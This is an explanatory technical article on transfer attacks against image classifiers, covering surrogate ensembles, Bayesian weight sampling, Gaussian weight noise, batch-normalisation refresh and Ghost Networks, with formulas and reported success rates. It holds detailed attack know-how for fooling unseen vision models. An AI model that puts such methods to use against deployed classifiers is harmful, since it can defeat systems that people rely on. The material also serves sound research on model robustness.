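# Bayesian weight sampling and random weight perturbation for surrogate ensembles in transfer attacks

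## What is a surrogate ensemble, and what does it mean to sample its weights?

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network mislabels it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a network they hold, the surrogate, and then uses the image against a network whose internals they cannot see, the target. Many such images fail to fool the target. Computing the alteration on several surrogates together, known as a surrogate ensemble, raises the chance of success, but training many networks takes a lot of computation.

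Weight sampling produces an ensemble with less computation than training each network separately. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Changing them slightly at random gives a slightly different network, so one trained network can supply many surrogates. The methods range from adding random noise to the weights to drawing them from an approximate Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data.

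### The attacker's position

An attack is white-box if the attacker can read the target's architecture and weights, and black-box if not. Transfer attacks are black-box. Some black-box attackers send the target a large number of images and train a surrogate on its outputs, but the attacks covered here send the target only the finished image.

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes this no-query threat model. The attacker knows the target's architecture, its training set and a reasonable prior for its weights, which in practice means the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). The attacker does not know the weights and gets no feedback. Part of the paper drops the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. Knowing the training set is also a strong assumption, reasonable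 for public benchmarks such as ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) or CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories) but much less so for a company's private data.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits how far the image may change. Most experiments cap the change to each pixel value (the L-infinity norm), on a scale from 0 to 255. Budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are common, and success rates at different budgets are not comparable. Some experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm). An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Attacks below are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

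The usual score is the transfer success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, counting only examples made from images it classifies correctly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a "fooling rate" of $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. The two scores agree when every example fools the surrogate and diverge for weaker attacks.

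### I-FGSM, and how an example overfits

A classifier with weights $w$ assigns an image $x$ a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$ for each label $y$. Its loss on the true label is $L(x,y,w)=-\log p(y\mid x,w)$, which grows as the probability of that label falls. After training has lowered this loss by adjusting the weights, an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned this into an iterative method, I-FGSM, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Starting from the clean image $x_0=x$, it repeats

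$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y,w)\big)\big\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

I-FGSM reliably fools the network whose gradients it uses, but the images it produces often fail against other networks. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues ran it for 50 steps at a budget of 8/255 on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image network. Every image fooled that ResNet-50, but the average success rate against ten other ImageNet networks was 27.69%, ranging from 12.80% to 39.22%. The attack can also fail when the target has the same architecture but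 different weights. When Gubri and colleagues made examples on one ResNet-50 at 4/255 and tested them on another, only 47.81% worked.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as overfitting. They compare crafting an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as generalisation. With a single surrogate, I-FGSM increases the loss greedily and can stop at a local maximum that exists only in that network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found a possible example of this in VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They plotted the labels that five networks gave to images on a two-dimensional slice through image space around one photograph. The networks' decision boundaries lined up well, but only VGG-16 had a small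 hole of wrong labels inside the region it otherwise classified correctly. An adversarial example that lands in that hole fools VGG-16 but not the other four networks.

If attacks overfit the surrogate, more steps should hurt transfer, and in the experiments by Dong and colleagues they mostly did. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, going from one FGSM step to ten I-FGSM steps raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100% but lowered it on Inception v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. Transfer fell in ten of the twelve pairings of ordinary networks they tried.

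Later results are mixed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Li and colleagues, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM (43.06% versus 30.51%), while on ImageNet the two transferred about equally well. So the gap between surrogate and target is consistent, but whether extra steps lower transfer seems to depend on the dataset and the budget.

### Attacking several networks at once

If the problem is too little training data, the obvious remedy is to add more, which here means optimising against more networks. Other remedies work on a single network, such as adding momentum to the updates or randomly resizing the image at each step. Liu and colleagues hypothesised that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They held out each of five ImageNet networks in turn as the target and optimised examples for 100 images against the other four.

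Untargeted attacks made on the ensemble succeeded against the held-out network 94% to 100% of the time. Attacks made on single surrogates with the same kind of optimiser succeeded 61% to 95% of the time, even though they changed the images more (a root-mean-square change of about 23 pixel levels, against about 17 for the ensemble). Against GoogLeNet, however, examples made on VGG-16 alone did as well as the ensemble's, at 95%. The near-perfect success rates are also partly due to the size of the changes, since a cap of 8 levels per pixel would limit the root-mean-square change to at most 8.

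The benefit was clearer for targeted attacks. With a single surrogate, at most 4% of examples received the chosen label from another network. With four surrogates, and again somewhat larger changes, between 11% and 46% received it from the held-out network.

Another measurement in the same work helps explain why using several networks makes such a difference. The gradients of different networks at the same image were almost at right angles, so the step that raises one network's loss fastest has little in common with the best step for another. Following one network's gradient is therefore a poor way to find directions that work on all of them.

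Liu and colleagues could download their five networks pretrained. An attacker who wants more surrogates than are available, or whose task has no public networks, has to train them, and the compute required grows in proportion to their number. The standard approach is to train a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of one architecture, each trained independently from its own random initialisation and with its own random ordering of the training images. Gubri and colleagues call the compute needed for independent training prohibitive, and Li and colleagues give the same reason for seeking an alternative.

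### From a list of networks to a distribution over weights

An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data still doesn't know its weights, because they also depend on the random initial weights and the random batches of images used at each training step. To the attacker, the target's weights are therefore a random variable, and an attack should work well on average over the values they might take.

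Bayesian statistics supplies a candidate distribution. The weight posterior is

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels, and $p(w)$ is the prior, which expresses what weights are plausible before any data. It gives high density to weights that fit the labels and that the prior does not rule out.

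Ordinary training already has an interpretation in these terms. With $N$ training images and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Multiplying both terms by $N$ turns the sum into the negative log-likelihood and the penalty into the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/(N\lambda)$, up to a constant. The minimum is the point of highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

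Gubri and colleagues then write the attack as a search for the change $\delta$ that makes the true label least probable on average over the posterior:

$$\delta^*\in\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\,p(y\mid x+\delta,w).$$

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a network with millions of weights. A Monte Carlo average over $M$ weight samples $w_1,\dots,w_M$ takes its place:

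$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y\mid x+\delta,w_i).$$

The usual attack with one surrogate is the crudest version, because it replaces the whole distribution over weights with the MAP estimate. When the target's architecture is unknown, the attacker also averages over several architectures, sampling weights for each and counting each architecture in proportion to how well it explains the data. In their experiments, Gubri and colleagues assume that all the architectures explain the data equally well.

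The formulation assumes that a network trained in the usual way resembles a draw from the posterior. The evidence for this is empirical, and Gubri and colleagues list the assumption as a threat to the validity of their work.

If the attacker copies the target's training method, the members of a deep ensemble are exact samples of what the target's weights might have been, because they come from the same random process as the target. Gubri and colleagues conclude that with unlimited computing power, nothing could beat a deep ensemble against a target of the same architecture, provided the attack finds the minimum. Methods that need less computing try to approximate the deep ensemble. The argument does not apply to a target of a different architecture, because no setting of a ResNet's weights makes it a VGG network.

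The word "posterior" also has a looser use in this literature. Li and colleagues begin by assuming, rather than inferring from data, that the posterior is a Gaussian centred on one trained network's weights $\hat w$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. They choose this shape because the distribution of possible targets is unknown, so the attacker may as well explore all directions equally. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the attack becomes the ordinary one on a single surrogate. A weight sample is therefore any complete set of weights that comes either from a posterior or from perturbing a trained network, and the attack treats both the same way.

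### The attack loop

Weight samples need only a small change to I-FGSM, and there are two ways to make it. In the averaged loop, the attacker computes the pixel gradient on each of $M$ samples at every step, takes the mean, and moves along its sign:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x_t,y,w_i)\Big)\Big\}.$$

In the one-sample loop, each step uses the gradient of a different weight sample. Gubri and colleagues shuffle a stored pool of samples and cycle through it. If the pool covers several architectures, each step takes one sample per architecture and averages their gradients. Li and colleagues note that new samples can also be drawn at every step, as though the ensemble had infinitely many members.

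With a pool of 15 samples and 50 steps, the averaged loop needs 750 gradient computations per image. Cycling needs 50, as many as the ordinary attack on one network, and visits each sample three or four times. The number of gradient computations no longer depends on the size of the pool, although with 50 steps any samples beyond the fiftieth go unused. Cycling doesn't help FGSM, which has only one step and must average over all the samples at once.

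The loops follow slightly different paths because averaging gradients and then taking the sign can give a different direction from taking each sign first. If three samples give gradients of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5 at some pixel, their mean is −0.1, so the averaged loop moves the pixel down. The one-sample loop uses the gradients one at a time. If they stay the same between steps, it moves the pixel up twice and down once, for a net step up. Each of its steps is the same size, so the large gradient does not outweigh the two small ones as it does in the averaged loop.

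It is also noisier. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) treat an ensemble attack as stochastic gradient descent and argue that differences between the networks' gradients can lead it into poor local optima. Their method, SVRE, reduces that variance. When Li and colleagues ran it with four surrogate architectures against seven ImageNet targets at 8/255, it reached 57.52%, compared with 46.58% for the plain ensemble attack on the same four. Weight samples close to one trained network probably disagree less than four different architectures do, so I would not expect SVRE to help as much with them.

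### Averaging probabilities and averaging losses

The objective above averages probabilities, while the averaged loop increases the average loss. These objectives differ, although papers often treat them as the same, and Li and colleagues write them as equal when deriving their attack. Suppose two weight samples assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true label. The mean probability is 0.5, and its loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. The separate losses are 0.105 and 2.303, and their mean is 1.204.

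The gap can change which perturbation the attacker prefers. A second perturbation that brings both samples to 0.45 lowers the mean probability from 0.5 to 0.45, which is better for the attacker, but also lowers the mean loss from 1.204 to 0.799, which is worse. If there are only two classes, the second perturbation fools both networks and the first fools only one, even though the first has the higher mean loss.

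The gradients show where this comes from. Write $p_i$ for the probability that sample $i$ gives the true label, and $L_i$ for its loss. Then

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x L_i,\qquad \nabla_x\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i L_i\Big)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\nabla_x L_i.$$

Averaging probabilities puts nine tenths of the weight on the sampled network that still gives the right answer with 0.9 confidence, whereas averaging losses gives equal weight to the network that the image already fools.

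The distinction doesn't matter in the one-sample loop, because there the gradient of the loss is the gradient of $-p_i$ divided by the positive number $p_i$. The two gradients have the same sign at every pixel, so I-FGSM takes the same step with either.

The averaged loop has been measured on networks of different architectures, though not on weight samples. Liu and colleagues had averaged probabilities before taking the logarithm. Dong and colleagues compared that choice with averaging losses and with averaging logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities at its last step. They held out each of four networks in turn and attacked the other three with I-FGSM. Averaging probabilities instead of losses changed success on the held-out network by between −0.4 and +2.2 percentage points. Averaging logits beat the better of those two methods by 2.5 to 9.0 points every time.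 An attack that averages several samples per step can therefore gain or lose a few points through the choice of what to average alone.

### Where the samples come from

Both loops take the weight samples as given. The methods in the table for getting these samples differ in what the attacker must have beforehand. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights saved along a training run. cSGLD adds noise during training and periodically restarts the learning rate, so that one run yields samples from several solutions.

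| Source of weight samples | What the attacker does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on fixed weights | Adds random noise to the weights of a trained network | Trained weights only |
| Random masks | Switches off random parts of a trained network during the attack | Trained weights only |
| Fitted posterior | Fits a distribution to saved weights (SWAG) or samples during a noisy training run (cSGLD) | Training data, with some further training for SWAG or a full run for cSGLD |
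| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing network further so that it tolerates weight noise, then adds the noise | Trained weights, training data and a short further run |
| Independent training | Trains every member of a deep ensemble from scratch | Training data and one full training run per network |

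## Does random noise on a trained network's weights help by itself?

The simplest way to get weight samples is to add isotropic Gaussian noise to the weights of one trained network, without retraining. The $k$-th sample is $w_0+e_k$, where $w_0$ denotes the trained weights and $e_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$, so every weight gets independent noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$.

Noise helps by itself. It raised the transfer success rate against every target in the experiments below, by about 1 to 28 percentage points. The gain varies a lot with the target and disappears if $\sigma$ is badly chosen. For networks with batch normalisation, repairing the noisy copies can also take more computation than the attack.

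### What weight noise does to the input gradient

An iterative attack uses the surrogate only for its input gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, ran one of the main tests of weight noise, and the appendix to *LGV*, by Gubri and colleagues, works out how the noise changes that gradient. For small noise,

$$\nabla_x L(x,y,w_0+e)\approx\nabla_x L(x,y,w_0)+Je,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

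The entry $J_{ij}$ of the matrix $J$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Because $e$ is normal with covariance $\sigma^2I$, the change $Je$ is normal with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}$.

To first order, then, attacking a noisy copy is the same as attacking the original network with noise added to its gradient. The network determines, through $J$, which pixels have noisy gradients and which of those gradients vary together, whereas white noise would be independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere.

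A logistic classifier on two-pixel images illustrates this. It gives label 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, so for an image with true label 1 the loss is $-\log p$ and the input gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$. For $w=(2,1)$ and $x=(1,-1)$, we get $w\cdot x=1$, $p=0.731$, and a gradient of $(-0.538,-0.269)$.

Now add the noise $e=(0.1,-0.1)$. The weights become $(2.1,0.9)$, the score $w\cdot x$ rises to 1.2, $p$ rises to 0.769, and the exact gradient is $(-0.486,-0.208)$. For the first-order estimate, differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights gives

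$$J=p(1-p)\,wx^{\mathsf T}-(1-p)\,I.$$

The first term, $(0.079,0.039)$, arises because noise changes the classifier's confidence, which rescales the gradient at both pixels by the same factor. The second term, $(-0.027,0.027)$, is the direct effect of the noise on each pixel's own weight. Adding both terms to the original gradient gives $(-0.486,-0.203)$, which is within 0.006 of the exact answer at both pixels.

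The same $J$ gives the covariance over all possible noise draws:

$$\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}=\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix}0.170&0.208\\0.208&0.255\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation between the two pixel gradients is 0.996, even though the noise on the weights is independent, because most of that noise affects the gradients through the shared confidence term.

In this example both signs stay negative, so I-FGSM would take the same step with the noisy copy as with the original. This is nearly always true of a linear classifier, where the sign of a pixel's gradient can change only if the noise flips the sign of that pixel's weight. In a deep network, a pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from many paths that partly cancel, so it can be close to zero and change sign under small noise.

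Those sign changes affect how far each pixel moves. Suppose weight noise makes a pixel's gradient normally distributed with mean $g>0$ and standard deviation $s$. In the one-sample loop, each step moves that pixel up with probability $\Phi(g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and down otherwise. If $g$ and $s$ stay the same for ten steps and the pixel doesn't reach its limit, the expected net movement is $10\,(2\Phi(g/s)-1)$ steps up. For $g=0.02$, this is 6.8 steps when $s=0.02$ and 1.6 steps when $s=0.1$.

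So the attack changes a pixel less when the gradient at that pixel depends heavily on the exact weights. This seems desirable, since the target has different weights. But the effect follows from the first-order formula, and the experiments below don't test it separately.

### Measured gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested adding noise to fixed weights before they tried fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-18 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and six target models with other architectures. I-FGSM's average success rate rose from 43.06% to 57.36% at $\sigma=0.012$, the best value they tried. Single-step FGSM's rose from 30.51% to 36.22%. All six targets became easier to fool, but PyramidNet remained hard, with I-FGSM's success rate rising from 12.70% to 19.61%.

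The gains were larger on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8/255. Across ten targets, the average success rate rose from 27.69% to 51.06% with I-FGSM and from 27.12% to 40.16% with FGSM. The smallest I-FGSM gain was 14 percentage points, against PNASNet, and the largest was 28, against a DenseNet. Success against Inception v3 nearly doubled, from 15.60% to 31.04%. The I-FGSM examples still fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate every time.

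I-FGSM gained more than FGSM on both datasets. One likely reason is that FGSM uses its weight samples for a single step, while I-FGSM can draw new ones at every step.

Gubri and colleagues found smaller gains. Their version, called RD (random directions), used a different noisy copy of a ResNet-50 at each of 50 attack steps, with $\sigma=0.005$. They attacked ImageNet networks at 4/255. The table gives averages over three runs, each with a different surrogate and different images. The last column shows a rival method that randomly resizes the image during the attack and leaves the weights unchanged.

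| Target | No noise | Weight noise | Ratio of the two | Random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 60.6% | 1.34 | 75.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 40.5% | 1.37 | 56.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8% | 39.9% | 1.39 | 59.6% |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5% | 44.4% | 1.41 | 61.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 22.9% | 1.31 | 41.6% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 22.7% | 1.37 | 39.7% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 13.9% | 1.34 | 27.7% |
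| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 1.25 | 15.2% |

Noise raised the success rate by 15.3 percentage points against another ResNet-50 but by only 1.3 points against Inception v3. The relative increase varied much less, from a quarter to two fifths across all targets, so most of the difference in points comes from how often the plain attack already worked. The points matter more to an attacker, and the 6.6% success rate against Inception v3 with noise is still very low. Taken alone, the gain against Inception v3 is also uncertain, because the success rates with and without noise have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 points across runs.

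The pattern was similar when Gubri and colleagues limited the image change to a Euclidean length of 3 instead of capping the change to each pixel. Adding noise to the weights raised the success rate against another ResNet-50 from 53.9% to 74.4% and against Inception v3 from 7.9% to 11.2%.

The results differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because their ImageNet test used twice the budget. Their later work suggests that the choice of networks also matters. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) again attacked from a ResNet-50 at 8/255, this time with $\sigma=0.006$. Four of the ten targets had the same architectures as before. The other six were four vision transformers, a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention.

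Plain I-FGSM averaged 20.47% there, and adding weight noise raised the average to about 28.0%. (The second figure is calculated from the paper's 45.09% for weight noise combined with input noise, which it reports as 17.05 points above weight noise alone.) The gain of 7.6 points is about a third of the 23.4-point gain in the earlier paper.

The harder targets don't fully explain the drop. Since noise helped against all ten targets, the average gain against the four architectures used in both papers was at most 19 points, even if the other six contributed almost nothing. In the earlier paper, the average gain against those four was 24 points. The pretrained networks and the test images both changed between the papers, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

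### Compared with other cheap changes to the attack

Other modifications also need only one trained network, and at least one of them works better than weight noise. In experiments by Gubri and colleagues, random resizing had a higher success rate than weight noise against all eight targets, and more than double its rate against Inception v3. Weight noise did better than adding momentum to the attack's updates against six targets, tied with it at 13.9% against Inception v1, and did slightly worse against Inception v3.

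The later experiments by Li and colleagues gave the same order. Random resizing averaged 44.47%, weight noise about 28.0% and momentum 27.05%. Admix, an attack that mixes small amounts of other images into the input, reached 38.19%, about 10 points above weight noise. In their earlier paper, weight noise had beaten Admix by 51.06% to 42.40%.

The later paper's main addition was noise on the input. At each iteration, the attack adds Gaussian noise to the current image before computing the gradient, then applies the resulting update to the image without the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, which is larger than the perturbation budget. The budget doesn't limit the noise because the finished adversarial image doesn't contain it.

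Using both kinds of noise gave the 45.09% average mentioned above and a higher success rate than weight noise alone against each target type that the paper plots. But with the paper's default settings of five weight samples and five noisy inputs, each step of the combined method needs 25 gradient computations, compared with one for plain I-FGSM. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging more gradients.

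### White noise on the gradient does not help

If weight noise amounts to noise on the input gradient, adding noise directly to the gradient would be much simpler. As a control, Gubri and colleagues added white noise to the pixel gradient of the unmodified ResNet-50 at every I-FGSM step, with standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$. No setting improved the success rate against any of the eight targets, whichever norm limited the perturbation.

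This rules out one simple explanation for the gains, that random jitter alone frees the attack from local maxima of the surrogate's loss. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on the structure of the noise, meaning the covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}$ that the network gives it. A more direct test would be to add noise with exactly that covariance to the gradient and check whether the gains reappear.

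The input noise that Li and colleagues used also fits this account. To first order, it changes the gradient by the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, multiplied by the noise, so the network determines the structure of this change too.

The same appendix also shows that a single noisy copy is no better a surrogate than the original network. Gubri and colleagues moved the ResNet-50's weights along ten random directions and ran the whole attack on one moved copy at a time. None of the ten directions improved transfer, and the results got steadily worse as the weights moved farther. Noise helped only if the attack used a new copy at each step. Li and colleagues likewise found that the success of their full method, which also fine-tunes the surrogate, increased with the number of samples they drew before the attack.

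That result also shows a limit of the first-order formula. If moving the weights had a linear effect on transfer, reversing a harmful direction would make it helpful, so about half of all random directions would help. The chance that all ten would hurt would then be 1 in 1,024. The damage to a single copy must therefore come mainly from curvature, which the formula leaves out.

Curvature also matters for the averaged loop. The linear term $Je$ has mean zero, so it cancels as the number of samples per step grows. With five samples, its standard deviation falls to 45% of what it is for one, and with very many samples it disappears. What remains comes from the average loss over the noise, which to second order is

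$$\mathbb{E}_e\,L(x,y,w_0+e)\approx L(x,y,w_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_w^2L(x,y,w_0)\big).$$

The trace is the sum of the loss's curvature along every weight. An attack that averages over many copies therefore favors images with a high loss on the original network and an even higher loss at nearby weights. A slightly different network is also likely to get these images wrong.

### How much noise to add

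Gubri and colleagues report that the useful range of $\sigma$ is narrow. With too little noise, the attack effectively uses a single surrogate. If the noise is too large, the copies no longer classify images properly, so raising their loss gives little information about how to fool a working network.

The values of $\sigma$ that worked were 0.005 and 0.006 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 0.012 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are small, but the noise changes every weight at once, so the total perturbation is larger than they suggest. A ResNet-50 has $P=25{,}557{,}032$ weights, and the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{P}$, which is 25.3 for $\sigma=0.005$. With so many weights, this length hardly varies (its standard deviation is about 0.004), so practically every copy lies at the same distance from the original, and choosing $\sigma$ amounts to choosing that distance. Gubri and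 colleagues justify the first-order formula by the small value of $\sigma$, but its accuracy depends on the effect of the whole vector, which is a reason not to rely too much on the formula.

The noisy copies remain good classifiers when the noise level is well chosen. Li and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of their CIFAR-10 network at $\sigma=0.009$, a little below the best value for the attack. The worst copy had a test accuracy of 90.59%, compared with 91.68% for the original network. On ImageNet, the 50 noisy copies that Gubri and colleagues used had an accuracy of 76.17% as a group, compared with 76.14% for the original network.

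A rough calculation shows why accuracy collapses when $\sigma$ is too large. Each unit in a network sums its weighted inputs. If the weights behave like random numbers with standard deviation $s$, noise multiplies the variance of that sum by $1+\sigma^2/s^2$. With $\sigma=s$, half of the variance is noise after one layer, and after ten such layers the original signal accounts for only 1/1,024 of the variance. Real networks tolerate more noise because trained weights are not random and a ResNet's skip connections carry signals past some of its layers, but the damage still compounds with depth.

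The same calculation suggests that noise with a single $\sigma$ affects layers very differently. Convolutional networks are commonly initialised so that the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For a unit that reads a 3-by-3 patch of 512 channels, that is 0.021, and noise with $\sigma=0.005$ is 24% as large as the weights. For a unit that reads a single position of 64 channels, it is 0.177, and the same noise is only 3% as large. Training changes these figures, but a wide layer can reach its limit while a narrow one has barely changed. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights would even this out. *RaPA* (2025), an attack that prunes random weights at each step, also treats layers differently, applying the pruning only to selected ones.

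The attacker also has to find a good $\sigma$ without access to the target. Gubri and colleagues chose theirs using 2,000 ImageNet training images and kept the same value for all targets, to avoid tuning it to any one of them. But they tested the candidate values against the same eight networks they later used as targets. An attacker would have to tune $\sigma$ on other networks, and the best value for those may not be the best for the target. The best $\sigma$ also depends on the starting point, and was twice as large around an averaged network.

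### Repairing batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, use batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each channel's activations, divides by their standard deviation, and stores running estimates of both. After training, the network uses the stored estimates for every new image.

Weight noise makes those stored values wrong. In the rough calculation above, noise a tenth as large as the weights increases the variance of a layer's output by only 1%. This increase compounds with each layer, so after 50 layers the variance is 64% too high. A noisy copy can therefore fail because its activations are on the wrong scale, even if its weights would otherwise make a useful surrogate.

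The attacker can correct the scale of the noisy copy's activations by running training images through it and recording new batch-normalisation means and variances. This refresh doesn't change any weights. Gubri and colleagues did it with 10% of the training data each time they changed the weights. It can't remove the noise mixed into the activations, so it doesn't make large values of $\sigma$ usable.

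The refresh takes much more computation than adding the noise. Each copy needs about 128,000 forward passes, a tenth of the number of images in ImageNet's training set (about 1.28 million). The 50 copies in the RD experiment therefore need 6.4 million, equal to five passes through the whole training set. Attacking 2,000 images for 50 steps takes only 100,000 gradient computations. The attacker refreshes the 50 copies once and can reuse them on any number of images, but for a small batch the refresh is by far the largest part of the computation. Gubri and colleagues used only ten noisy copies when choosing $\sigma$ because of this computation. Drawing new copies at every step, as the Bayesian formulation allows, would be impractical if each needed its own refresh.

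Adding noise requires only the trained weights, but refreshing the statistics also requires images like those the network was trained on. An attacker who downloaded the network without its data would have to use other images or accept stale statistics.

Vision transformers usually avoid the problem because they use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from each input instead of storing them. Noisy copies of a transformer would therefore need no refresh. However, Li and colleagues and Gubri and colleagues added noise only to convolutional networks and used transformers, if at all, as targets, so their values of $\sigma$ don't indicate how much noise a transformer surrogate can take.

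## What do dropout, pruning and learned weight changes do during the attack?

Besides adding Gaussian noise, an attacker can get a new network at every attack step by switching off random units, rescaling parts of the network, setting random weights to zero, or computing a weight change from the image under attack. Each of these methods can raise the transfer success rate of a single trained network without estimating a posterior. The benefit is less certain when the attacker already has several weight samples. The same method raises the success rate by about 9 percentage points with one kind of sample and lowers it by about 1 point with another.

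### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues wanted larger ensembles than the roughly ten networks used in competition entries at the time (*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, 2018). At each step, their attack makes a randomly altered copy of one trained network (a "ghost"), computes one gradient from it and discards the copy. This is the one-sample loop with an unlimited number of surrogates, and it needs hardly more computation than plain I-FGSM.

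For networks without skip connections, the damage is dropout. Dropout is normally a training technique that sets random activations to zero, but here the attack applies it to every block of a network that has finished training. If $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, the ghost computes

$$x_{l+1}=f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l\odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right),$$

where each entry of the mask $r_l$ is 0 with probability $\Lambda$ and 1 otherwise. Dividing by $1-\Lambda$ keeps the expected input unchanged. In a fully connected layer, zeroing an input has the same effect as zeroing every weight that reads it, so each mask gives a weight sample. In a convolutional layer the match is only approximate. The same weights read every position in the image, while the mask can remove a value at one position and keep it at the next.

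For residual networks, the attack creates a ghost network by rescaling the skip connections. Each block then outputs $\lambda_l x_l+F(x_l)$ instead of $x_l+F(x_l)$, with $\lambda_l$ drawn uniformly between $1-\Lambda$ and $1+\Lambda$.

Li, Bai and colleagues set $\Lambda$ for each network at the point where its ImageNet accuracy had dropped by about 10 percentage points. This gave dropout rates of only 0.6% for Inception v3 and 1.2% for Inception v4. For the skip connections, $\Lambda$ was 0.22 in ResNet-50, 0.16 in ResNet-101 and 0.12 in ResNet-152. Well-chosen Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by about one point at most in the experiments above.

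Deeper networks tolerate a smaller $\Lambda$ because the random factors multiply. A signal that enters the first of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and follows the skip connections is multiplied by 16 random factors, each with variance $\Lambda^2/3$. The standard deviation of their product is $\sqrt{(1+\Lambda^2/3)^{16}-1}=0.54$. The same calculation gives 0.57 for the 33 blocks of ResNet-101 and 0.52 for the 50 blocks of ResNet-152, so all three networks lose 10 points of accuracy at about the same total distortion.

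The table shows how well ten-step I-FGSM transferred at 8/255. Each figure is an average over eight targets, three of which had been adversarially trained to resist such attacks.

| Networks attacked | Gradients per image | From ResNet-50 (skip scaling) | From Inception v3 (dropout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 10 | 16.3% | 5.3% |
| One ghost for all steps | 10 | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| A new ghost at each step | 10 | 23.4% | 6.3% |
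| The same ten ghosts at each step | 100 | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Ten new ghosts at each step | 100 | 35.9% | 12.3% |

A single ghost is a much worse surrogate than the original, just as a single noisy copy was. Using a new ghost at every step more than recovers the loss, although with dropout on Inception v3 the net gain is only one point. The last two rows use the same number of gradients and differ only in the number of distinct ghosts, 10 or 100, which accounts for 7.1 points on ResNet-50 and 6.0 on Inception v3.

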